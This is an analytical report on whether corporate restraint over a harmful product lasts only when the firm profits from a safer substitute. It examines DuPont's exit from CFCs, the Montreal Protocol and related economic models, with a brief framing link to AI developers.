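# Does safety restraint last only when the restraining firm owns the substitute? CFCs, later phaseouts and AI

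## The claim, and what a firm weighs when it gives up a product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that for decades cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded insulating foam. They also destroy the stratospheric ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty meant to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Six months later DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making them altogether and sell replacements. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a complete phaseout.

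DuPont won praise for this, and some suspicion. When it first supported international limits in 1986, observers suspected it of using the negotiations to create a market for substitutes and then capture it, as Falkner (2005) recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. People have concluded from this that a firm gives up a dangerous product, and keeps to the decision, only when it profits from the safer one. That conclusion matters to anyone who hopes companies will voluntarily hold back harmful products, including those who hope AI developers will limit their general-purpose models while earning money from safer, narrower systems.

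In this report, restraint means a firm's decision to stop, limit or not develop a product because of the harm it may do. The original product is the one the firm gives up. The substitute is a product presented as safer that serves some or all of the same uses. A firm owns the substitute when it stands to profit from it through patents, know-how, manufacturing plant or market position.

The lesson combines two independent claims. The sufficiency claim is that owning the substitute is enough for lasting restraint. The necessity claim is that no firm restrains itself for long without owning one.

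If a firm had a workable substitute but kept selling the original, or fought the rule against it, that would be evidence that owning a substitute is not sufficient for lasting restraint. *Environmental lobbying, innovation and the green transition* (2026) describes how polluting firms might develop clean technology to prepare for a cleaner market while lobbying to protect the old one for as long as they can. The change comes more slowly if these firms, rather than outsiders, hold the patents on the clean technology. Owning a substitute would not be necessary if a firm gave up a product for good with nothing to sell in its place, for example because lawsuits had made the product ruinous.

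DuPont's exit from CFCs cannot settle either claim, because the company had promising substitutes and faced the threat of regulation at the same time. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), a study of DuPont's regulatory strategy, Maxwell and Briscoe give weight to both factors and to the poor profits the company was by then making on CFCs. The informative cases are those in which a firm had one of these two factors, a substitute or regulatory pressure, but not the other.

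Both claims also depend on what "lasting" means, so the same test should apply to every case. A restraint lasts if the product stays off the market, the firm does not lobby to reverse the rule that keeps it off, and rivals do not take over the sales. The test is demanding, and the condition about rivals is unfair in that a firm does not control them. It is included because when a company closes its plant and a competitor expands to serve the same customers, most of the harm continues.

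The historical record can show whether a restraint lasted, but why it lasted is a separate question. One explanation, drawn from DuPont's case, is that the restraint was commercially stable, meaning the firm had no financial reason to reverse it while rivals and customers acted in their own interest.

### The firm's comparison

A firm with a harmful product and a possible substitute has three courses open to it, and each has a value:

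- Continuing is worth the original's profit minus the expected cost of liability, regulation and lost reputation.
- Withdrawing alone is worth the substitute's profit while rivals still sell the original.
- Backing a ban, if the ban passes, is worth the substitute's profit when nobody may sell the original.

"Expected cost" here means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-five chance of losing 10 has an expected cost of 2.

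The substitute's profit appears twice because it can differ greatly between the two settings. A safer product often costs more to make, and the added safety may benefit strangers rather than the buyer. In that case, few customers will switch while the original is still on sale. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that the CFC substitutes known at the start of the 1980s "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company's eventual replacements were projected to sell for five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs. Once the original is off the market, that high price makes the substitute more attractive to sell.

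Suppose, as an invented example, that the original product earns 10 and continuing to sell it costs 2, so continuing is worth 8. The substitute earns 3 if the firm withdraws alone and 12 under a ban. The firm will not withdraw alone, since 3 is less than 8, but it will back a ban, since 12 is more. If the cost of continuing rises to 8, perhaps because injured people have begun to win in court, continuing is worth only 2, and the firm will withdraw alone if it cannot get a ban. The table adds some variations.

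| Situation | Continue | Withdraw alone | Under a ban | What pays the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the substitute, continuing costs 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 | Keep selling and lobby for a ban |
| Owns the substitute, continuing costs 8 | 2 | 3 | 12 | Lobby for a ban, or withdraw if none is coming |
| No substitute, continuing costs 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Keep selling and oppose a ban |
| No substitute, continuing costs 11 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Withdraw |
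| Rivals can copy the substitute, continuing costs 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | Keep selling and oppose a ban |

A firm that owns the substitute gives up the product voluntarily once continuing costs it more than 7, while a firm without the substitute does so only once that cost exceeds 10. So ownership makes exit easier, but it is not logically necessary. If the necessity claim is true, it is true only because liability and regulation seldom cost a firm more than its whole profit from the product, which has to be checked case by case. The claim that ownership is sufficient looks even weaker on these numbers. In the first row, the firm owns the substitute but keeps selling the original. A ban would make it stop, but it cannot enact one by itself.

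Backing a ban is also less risky for a firm than withdrawing the product itself. The firm can keep selling the original until the ban takes effect, so it loses little if the campaign fails. If it withdraws the product and its competitors keep selling theirs, it loses customers to them.

Time complicates all this. Suppose the firm in the second row does withdraw alone, and the cost of continuing then falls back to 2 because the lawsuits settle or a friendlier government takes office. Returning is now worth 8 and staying out is worth 3. A firm selling the substitute under a ban is in a steadier position, since repeal would take it from 12 down to 8 and it will therefore defend the rule. Yet even that depends on the 12 holding up. If patents lapse or rivals learn the process, and the substitute's profit drops to 6, the same firm acquires a reason to want the old product back. Ownership can run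 out, in other words, and restraint that rests on it may run out too. (Real firms would have to rebuild plants and win back customers before returning, so actual restraint is probably stickier than the arithmetic implies.)

The figures also cover only a total ban or none, but governments often shrink a market in stages. A cap on supply raises the price of whatever the firm may still sell, so the original product can earn good profits as it is phased out. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in the industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". For a firm in that position, a slow phaseout may be better than either unrestricted sales or an immediate ban.

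Firms can themselves add to the cost of continuing to sell a product, because they supply much of the science that regulators use to judge it. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) models when firms will use that position to seek stricter standards for their own products. A company with a replacement ready has less to lose from evidence against the original product, and sometimes gains by publishing it.

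### Why incumbents drag their feet, and why some ask for the rule

The example assumes the substitute already exists, but somebody has to develop it first, and the company best placed to do so may have the least reason to. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards, the monopolist gains only P′ − P, because the new profit replaces the old. If the invention is a large enough improvement, the outside inventor gains all of P′. Arrow called existing monopoly power "a strong disincentive to further innovation", and economists now call this the replacement effect.

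If an incumbent earns 8 from the original product, and a substitute able to win the whole market on its merits would earn 12, the incumbent gains 4 by developing the substitute and a newcomer gains 12. At a development cost of 6, the newcomer develops the substitute and the incumbent does not. If everyone expects a ban, however, the incumbent will lose its 8 whatever it does, so it also gains the full 12 from having the substitute. This suggests that the threat of a rule has some of its effect years before any exit, by making it worthwhile for the incumbent to own a substitute. Consistent with this, Maxwell and Briscoe record that DuPont stopped funding research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when the pressure for regulation had eased.

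Arrow analyzed inventions that cut the cost of making an existing good, and he assumed that the monopolist did not fear a rival inventing first. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product that competes with the old one. In one of its models, the firm that already sells the old product has more reason to innovate than an outsider if the new product is of higher quality. This result probably applies less to safer substitutes, because when the improvement protects third parties, the buyer may see a higher price without any gain in quality.

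The example has so far treated rivals as passive, but they matter more once a rule is expected, because it would apply to them too. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that a dominant firm can often do better by raising its competitors' costs than by undercutting their prices. Predatory pricing means losing money now in the hope of recovering it after rivals have left the market. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, because a competitor with higher costs cuts its output and the market price rises. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

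The dominant firm can profit from such a rule even if it raises the firm's own costs, as long as the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. If a standard adds 1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and 3 to its rivals', and the price rises by 2, the dominant firm makes 1 more on each unit it sells. Its customers pay for that gain, which is why Salop and Scheffman treated the practice as a problem for antitrust law.

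Environmental economists took up the idea to explain why some polluters ask for regulation. *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection* (Grey 2018) models a polluting firm that invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict rules, which shift market share away from a rival that has not invested. DuPont is one of the motivating cases. In some situations the environment gets protection only because the firm lobbied for it, and Grey finds that society is better off as a result.

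Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes an opposing effect. A regulator who sees that industry has found a cheap way to comply will tighten the standard, so a firm may prefer not to find one. In Puller's model, a firm with no competitors has only this incentive and innovates too little. When several firms compete, each also has a reason to innovate, to bring on a stricter rule that hurts the others. Puller cites Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards, annoying its competitor Maytag. He also cites claims that American carmakers delayed emission standards in the 1970s by stalling on the technology. The sufficiency claim is therefore strongest where the owner of the substitute has rivals who lack it. An industry that owns the substitute collectively may do better by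 withholding it.

A firm can also withdraw a product and back a ban on it as parts of one strategy. Lyon (2003), in *"Green" Firms Bearing Gifts*, reads DuPont's 1988 announcement as a signal to regulators that replacing CFCs would cost less than they had thought. The signal was more believable than lobbying because the company was committing itself. Lyon contrasts this with voluntary restraint in which a whole industry cleans up somewhat to avoid regulation. The American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct, Responsible Care, partly for this reason after the chemical disaster at Bhopal. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how firms can deter political action, which is costly for consumers, by giving them some of what they want in advance. Restraint of this kind needs no substitute, but it does need the threat of regulation to persist.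 It seems unlikely to last, since the firm's reason for it lapses when the public loses interest and no law binds its competitors.

Rules that pass often have two sorts of supporter: those who supply the public reason for the rule and those who have money at stake. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's alliance with environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

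Yandle mainly wanted to explain why such rules are so hard to remove. A regulation that came from a costly political bargain has organised defenders and tends to survive until something outside the bargain changes. Yandle's examples include new technology, shifts in costs and new information about who is paying. Any of these could undo a ban that rests on a firm's interest in a substitute.

The analogy is limited because a bootlegger sells the same liquor as the bar, so the Sunday law moves the trade to a different seller. Restraint does not count as lasting if rivals have taken over the sales. A firm's support for a ban therefore shows that the firm expects to gain, but not whether the harm will fall.

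### Oye and Maxwell on which rules last

Oye and Maxwell (1994) come closest to stating the lesson in the scholarly literature. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, they argue that regulations work best when they give tangible benefits to the regulated. They base this on environmental cases, including the Montreal Protocol, air-quality regulation and groundwater depletion.

They distinguish two situations, each named after an economist. George Stigler had argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In a "Stiglerian" situation, the regulated firms gain from the rule and lobby for it, while the costs are spread thinly over many others. Such rules tend to be stable. Mancur Olson had argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In an "Olsonian" situation, the rule's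 benefits are spread over many people and its costs fall on a few, who mobilise against it more effectively than the many defend it. This makes the rule unstable.

In the invented example, the firm that earns 12 under a ban and 8 without one is in a Stiglerian situation, while the firm with no substitute, which loses 8 if the ban passes, is in an Olsonian one.

Oye and Maxwell's remedy for the unstable situation is compensation, which can create incentives close to those that arise naturally in the stable one. Their earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), calls this "buying off powerful potential losers". It also acknowledges that in the stable situation the general interest may advance at the expense of consumers and of firms that would like to enter the market. The Montreal Protocol came to include a similar kind of payment, but to countries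 rather than firms. Developing countries objected that they had not caused the problem, and in 1990 the industrial countries agreed to a fund to help them with the change.

This thesis is weaker than the lesson people draw from DuPont, and more defensible. It covers only the stability of rules, which is one part of the test of lasting restraint, and it claims only tendencies. It also treats the substitute as one of several sources of benefit to the firm. If a payment can have the same effect, the firm does not need to own the substitute, although it may need some other benefit.

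It is less clear how well a payment would keep a firm's support for a ban over time. In the example, any payment above 8 would lead the firm with no substitute to accept a ban. But if the firm receives the money all at once, it would again gain 8 from repeal the next day. To keep the firm's support, the payment would have to continue for as long as the ban stands, as profit from a substitute does.

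Who else bears the cost also matters. Maxwell and Briscoe observed in 1997 that CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so the cost of switching was spread across many user industries and provoked little resistance. They expected the opposite for climate policy, with concentrated costs and dispersed benefits, so they doubted that the ozone treaty would serve as a model for it.

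## DuPont and CFCs, 1974 to 1988

In 1972, before anyone had claimed that CFCs were harmful, DuPont invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the chemicals' ecology because nearly a billion pounds of them were escaping into the air each year. Nineteen companies then set up a research panel that eventually spent at least $20 million, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

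In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Their argument was still a hypothesis, and nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone.

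DuPont had more to lose than any other firm. Maxwell and Briscoe put its share of CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s at more than half of the American total and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975 that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some of the chemicals endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the advertisement alongside a remark by DuPont's chairman the following month that the ozone-depletion theory was "a science fiction tale". Rome (2019), in *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, dates the first public version of the promise to 1974.

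The promise committed DuPont to little in the short run, because DuPont itself would judge which evidence was reputable. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols. Other large consumer-goods companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned all non-essential ones. DuPont had hoped to sell a less damaging propellant of its own but ran out of time, and much of the market went to cheap alternatives such as pump sprays and roll-on deodorants.

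The loss left American plants with spare capacity. Inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. European producers, whose governments had mostly rejected the American approach, kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market by acting alone. DuPont's managers had reason to remember that loss when the next round of regulation came.

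DuPont was also looking for replacements, and according to Falkner it spent about $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s. In 1980 the company published findings that several compounds were environmentally acceptable and physically suited to some existing uses. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal.

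The lobby soon faced little threat of regulation. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of ozone depletion from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the incoming Reagan administration disliked regulation. Dugoua (2023) notes in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Few customers would pay that with no rule in prospect, and research on substitutes stopped around 1981.

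### The 1986 shift and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that large amounts of ozone had been disappearing over Antarctica every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists argued over whether CFCs or natural processes were causing it, but the discovery changed the politics immediately.

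The EPA already faced a deadline. The Reagan administration had not acted on the agency's 1980 finding against CFCs, so the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. David Doniger, one of its lawyers, recalls in NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* that the settlement required the EPA to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986.

That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence. CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for lost aerosol sales, and growth of several percent a year looked likely to continue. When they put that growth into models like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report, they got significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should stop growing, and senior management agreed. Steed and the Alliance's director also believed that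 strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up.

In September 1986 DuPont published a position statement asking for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions under a protocol to the Vienna Convention. The company did not concede that CFCs had done any damage. It wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years, but that a limit would be prudent in the meantime because the main uncertainties could take decades to resolve. Neither customers nor regulators had given anyone a reason to commercialise replacements. If they did, DuPont thought it could introduce replacements in volume in roughly five years.

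Because demand was rising, even a limit at current levels meant that CFCs might run short. Customers in growing markets would not keep relying on them, and the producers understood that a freeze was a first step towards replacing CFCs. Once the industry had estimated that replacements were possible in five years, the EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phaseout within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

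The negotiations could still have failed. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and they accepted limits only at levels that left room for some growth. Within Reagan's cabinet, Donald Hodel proposed a "personal protection plan" instead of a treaty, and the NRDC explained to reporters that the plan meant hats and sunglasses. Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled the opponents in his administration. Britain was the most prominent European opponent of controls, but its term in the European Community presidency ended, and Germany, Denmark and Belgium took over as lead negotiators. Neither Reagan's decision nor the change of European negotiators had anything to do with the state of research on substitutes. Dugoua's account of both draws on the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator.

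On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required a 50% cut in the main CFCs, restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join, and provided for a possible ban on trade with those countries in goods made with CFCs. These terms mattered to DuPont, whose support depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage. The protocol did not control HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. The industry was counting on HCFCs as replacements.

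Users could achieve much of the 50% cut by recycling CFCs, using them more efficiently and switching to alternatives in the easier applications, so the cut did not require DuPont to have solved the hard problems. According to *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989), an Australian assessment, the consensus in 1987 was that the ozone layer had not yet been damaged and that halving production would protect it.

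### March 1988

Early in 1988, three US senators wrote to remind DuPont of its old promise. Richard Heckert, the chairman, replied on 4 March that the company stood by the promise, but that the science "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists working with NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. These losses were larger than models had predicted. Results from research flights over Antarctica, released shortly after the Montreal Protocol was signed, had also linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole.

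McFarland was the only panel member from industry, which makes Heckert's letter seem odd, though it is unclear how much McFarland was allowed to tell his employer before the report was published. After it was published, he and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, because restoring the ozone layer would require eliminating nearly all CFCs.

On 24 March DuPont called for a total phaseout. Its analysis now indicated that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal terms, even if governments carried them out in five years instead of ten. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year and its share of world supply at about a quarter, and noted that the statement gave no date for ending sales. Soon afterward, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran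 the division that made DuPont's Freon brand of CFCs, committed the company to an orderly phaseout by the turn of the century. He also urged governments to ratify the protocol quickly and begin tightening it.

In 1988 DuPont announced that it would withdraw from CFCs, kept selling them in the meantime, and asked governments to make other producers withdraw too. Still, it did not make its exit depend on having replacements ready. It said that if they came late, people might have to accept "changes in everyday living", such as redesigning airtight buildings to let in a breeze. Firms that had been DuPont's political allies for a decade, and owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment running on CFCs, began to worry about supply. Rival producers were less impressed. Mike Harris of the British company ICI said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually go.

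### What the exit was worth

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. In 1986 they brought in 2.2% of the company's revenue, took up 2% of its assets and employed 0.9% of its staff, according to figures that Dugoua cites. The two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been highly profitable since the late 1970s. Of the firm's three courses, continuing was worth little even before counting the expected cost of regulation, which was rising from 1985.

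DuPont had even less to gain from withdrawing alone. It had no new refrigerant ready to sell in place of CFC-12, and its customers could have bought CFCs from Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, or from ICI.

A worldwide ban changed what DuPont could earn from substitutes. If they sold at five times the price of CFCs, DuPont could match its old revenue on a fifth of the volume; at ten times the price, it would need only a tenth. But the substitutes were also more expensive to make. Andersen and colleagues report that in 1987 a team of experts assembled by the EPA put their production cost at three to five times that of CFCs, which were then selling for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. If we use $1.50 as the base for both projections, a kilogram of substitute would cost $4.50 to $7.50 to make and would sell for $7.50 to $15, leaving a margin of anywhere from zero to $10.50. That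 range is wide, but its midpoint is more than three times the price of a kilogram of CFC.

DuPont had to weigh this against the investment. Each substitute needed hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, and Falkner reports that DuPont spent over $30 million on research in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other producer. Those sums were about 5% and 7.5% of its $600 million in CFC sales. The expense also kept competitors out. CFCs were a commodity, but only a few large chemical companies could afford to develop substitutes, and they expected to specialise in different compounds. Greenpeace quotes Glas as saying that, with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70% of that about to disappear under regulation, "there is a tremendous market potential".

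In 1988 DuPont both had promising substitutes and faced the threat of regulation, but in some earlier years only one of these was true.

| Period | Replacements | Pressure on CFCs | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | None ready for aerosols | Strong, from consumers, states and federal agencies | Resisted controls and lost the US aerosol market |
| 1981–85 | Candidates identified, at two to five times the cost | Weak | Kept selling CFCs and stopped the research |
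| 1986–87 | Similar candidates, about five years from sale | Strong, with US rules expected and treaty talks under way | Revived the research and backed a worldwide limit |
| March 1988 | A leading refrigerant in safety tests, a few products on sale | Stronger, after the panel's report | Announced an exit and called for a total phaseout |

DuPont's conduct in the early 1980s is evidence against the claim that owning a substitute is enough to sustain restraint. The company had spent $70 million, knew which molecules were promising and was at least as well placed as anyone to make them, but it put them aside. However, the scientific estimates fell and rose along with the political pressure, so a company that cared only about the science might also have relaxed in 1982 and worried again in 1986.

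### Whether DuPont had a substitute in 1988

By the time of the announcement, DuPont had substitutes for some uses of CFCs. It had introduced new blowing agents for foam food packaging and new solvents for cleaning circuit boards. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, and DuPont had said in 1986 that HCFC-22 could replace CFC-12 in more refrigerators and air conditioners if manufacturers developed suitable equipment.

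Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that replacements for CFCs in their main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). DuPont's hopes rested on HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and could directly replace CFCs in many products, but it still had to pass health and environmental tests that would take five years or longer. Steed was optimistic but said "there aren't any guarantees". He had good reason to be cautious, because a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had recently proved so toxic to laboratory animals that the biologists, before finishing the test, advised the company not to count on it.

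DuPont also had competitors in developing substitutes. Allied-Signal was testing its own, and Japanese companies were working on others. In late 1987 and early 1988, CFC producers set up two joint programmes, with thirteen founding members between them, to test the toxicity and environmental effects of the new compounds. DuPont would therefore not be the only company with the safety data for its own best candidate.

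Many people nevertheless believe that the substitutes came first and the treaty followed. Doniger says companies resisted until they had figured out how to make alternatives, and then gave their support. Dugoua quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". Dugoua's study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, is the first to test this account quantitatively.

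Dugoua began with 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from a 1988 study of the candidates' environmental effects and two from histories of the treaty. She then searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every English name of each molecule (HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

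Both counts were low and nearly flat until 1987 and then rose steeply. A general boom in chemical research could have produced the same pattern, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have many similar uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to the substitutes' and subtracted their change after 1987 from the substitutes' change (difference-in-differences). From 1988 to 1992 the average substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year, an increase of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. Articles, which she followed to 1995, rose by more than 500%.

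A second method gave lower figures. About 40% of the patents name more than one molecule, and the first method counts those patents once for each molecule. Dugoua therefore treated the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared it with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other chemicals that had tracked the substitutes closely before the treaty. On this measure patents rose by about 135% and articles by about 177%. These estimates are probably safer because they avoid the double counting.

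The patent figures would be misleading if DuPont and others had finished the work in secret and patented it only when the treaty made it valuable. In that case, Dugoua reasons, filings should have jumped in the months after September 1987, as each firm hurried to file before its rivals. Instead, monthly filings rose gradually over two years, and the trend looks much the same for firms that had patented in the field before and for newcomers. Secrets would also have been hard to keep, because producers had to test the chemicals with their customers.

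DuPont and Allied are a partial exception. Like everyone else, they filed most of their patents from 1989 onwards, but in the weeks after the treaty both also applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua infers that they likely had a head start on some technologies.

Dugoua's results cannot show how much of the rise in patents was due to the treaty alone. She compares it with a world that had no ozone regime, so her estimate includes the effect of the stricter terms that governments agreed in 1990 and 1992. It probably also includes some effect of the Ozone Trends Panel and of DuPont's own announcement, since the increase becomes statistically clear only in 1989. She considered public opinion as a rival explanation, but found that patents rose sharply even for substitutes with purely industrial uses that consumers never see. Patent counts also miss unpatented know-how and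 include some inventions far from refrigeration, such as the asthma spray covered by the most-cited patent in the collection.

Still, this evidence is very hard to reconcile with the idea that substitutes were ready to use. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, at least on paper, and everyone in the industry knew that the substitutes would come from among the HCFCs and HFCs. But the industry still had to make them cheaply in bulk, establish that they were safe and adapt the machines that would use them, and most of that work came after the treaty.

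In 1988 DuPont had a credible lead in developing CFC substitutes, but not yet a product. It had the earlier research, the customers and the largest budget, and it could reasonably expect to be among the first to market. The lead turned out to be real. In 1988 the trade press did not expect any producer to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. DuPont did own the substitute under the definition used here, which requires only that a firm be placed to profit. But competitors might still have beaten it, and substitutes were worth developing only because governments were expected to restrict CFCs.

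DuPont accepted a limit in 1986, when its main replacements were still five years off, and spent heavily on them once a rule was in sight. This reverses part of the popular lesson. If firms accepted limits only after they had a safer product, governments could only wait for someone to invent one. Dugoua suggests that the treaty as a whole worked the same way. Modest but binding cuts in 1987 led firms to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of going further and made a full phaseout negotiable in 1990.

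### Why DuPont did it

DuPont has always maintained that it followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, speaking for the company, told Congress that nobody discussed the decision's financial effect during the week it was made. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews to support a version of this account. He argues that an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials shaped ozone policy, mainly by influencing the US government and DuPont. McFarland, who sat on the panel and advised the company, was an obvious channel for that influence.

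The timing of the 1988 announcement is hard to explain without the panel. The evidence changed a good deal between 4 and 24 March, while the market for substitutes can have changed little. Still, DuPont could have defended the Montreal terms as a reasonable precaution, as most of the industries that used CFCs continued to do. Falkner points out that the panel had not conclusively proved the CFC theory or recommended a particular policy.

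Maxwell and Briscoe place the turning point in 1986, when DuPont's managers already understood that a limit on CFCs would lead to a phaseout and that the substitutes would probably be more profitable. In their account, the 1988 announcement only accelerated a process that had begun two years earlier. If they are right, we might learn little about DuPont's motives from Bedsole's testimony, even if it is true, because the commercial direction was already settled and nobody needed to discuss money in March 1988.

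A cruder version of the profit explanation is that DuPont wanted to drop CFCs because its patents on them had expired. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that this was partly why the industry had backed the treaty. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. Their denial is believable, since CFCs had been sold since about 1930 and the basic patents must have expired long before the treaty.

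Fear of stricter American rules explains what DuPont did in 1986 better than either science or profit alone. The EPA was under a legal deadline, the aerosol ban had shown what happened when rules bound only American firms, and DuPont preferred a diluted international treaty to a faster domestic phaseout. As late as 1987 it told Congress that there was no crisis that "demands unilateral regulation". This explanation is part of the profit comparison, because the expected rules made continuing to produce CFCs so unattractive. It explains 1988 less well. Congress was considering bills that went beyond the Montreal terms, and DuPont expected the panel's findings to speed up regulation, but no law yet required anyone to abandon CFCs completely.

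Falkner emphasises what he calls technological power. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes on substitutes, so they depended on the producers to tell them what was feasible and how soon. That gave DuPont unusual influence. When it endorsed a total phaseout, EPA Administrator Lee Thomas called the news "an unmistakable signal" that alternatives could be available in the near future, even though the main ones were still in testing. Technological power explains why DuPont's choice mattered so much to others, but it explains less about why DuPont made that choice. Falkner suggests that the company moved early because it hoped to work with policymakers on the design of an "orderly" phaseout.

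Reputation probably mattered more to DuPont than the size of its CFC business would suggest. The senators' letter had embarrassed a company that prided itself on its environmental record, and its vice-president for external affairs argued internally that if DuPont did not announce first, another producer would take the credit. CFCs brought in 2.2% of DuPont's revenue, so losing 1% of its other sales would have cost it as much revenue as losing more than two-fifths of its CFC sales. Hoechst, the largest German producer, also depended little on CFCs, which made up about 0.5% of its turnover. It was moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals anyway, and it declared its support for an eventual phaseout nine months after DuPont.

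## What replaced CFCs, and who defended each new restriction

DuPont's announcement in March 1988 bound no other company, and the Montreal Protocol still required only a 50% cut. Over the next two years governments turned the cut into a full phaseout, and some producers encouraged them. The European Community decided to ban the main CFCs by 2000, and a day later President George H. W. Bush promised the same for the United States, "provided that safe substitutes are available". In spring 1989 Hoechst and Solvay, Germany's only CFC makers, set themselves an earlier deadline of 1995. They asked their government to seek the same reductions across Europe so that competitors would face them too.

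A technical panel under the protocol, which included industry experts, reported in 1989 that existing technology could cut CFC use by more than 95% by 2000. When the protocol's members met in London in June 1990, they therefore argued mostly about the phaseout date, and Falkner finds that governments' positions largely followed those of their companies. The Europeans wanted 1997, and Hoechst was ready for an early date. The United States and Japan wanted 2000, and DuPont doubted that a complete phaseout by 1997 was possible. The meeting settled on 2000. Governments moved the deadline to 1996 in Copenhagen two years later, after worse news about the ozone layer and quick progress on alternatives.

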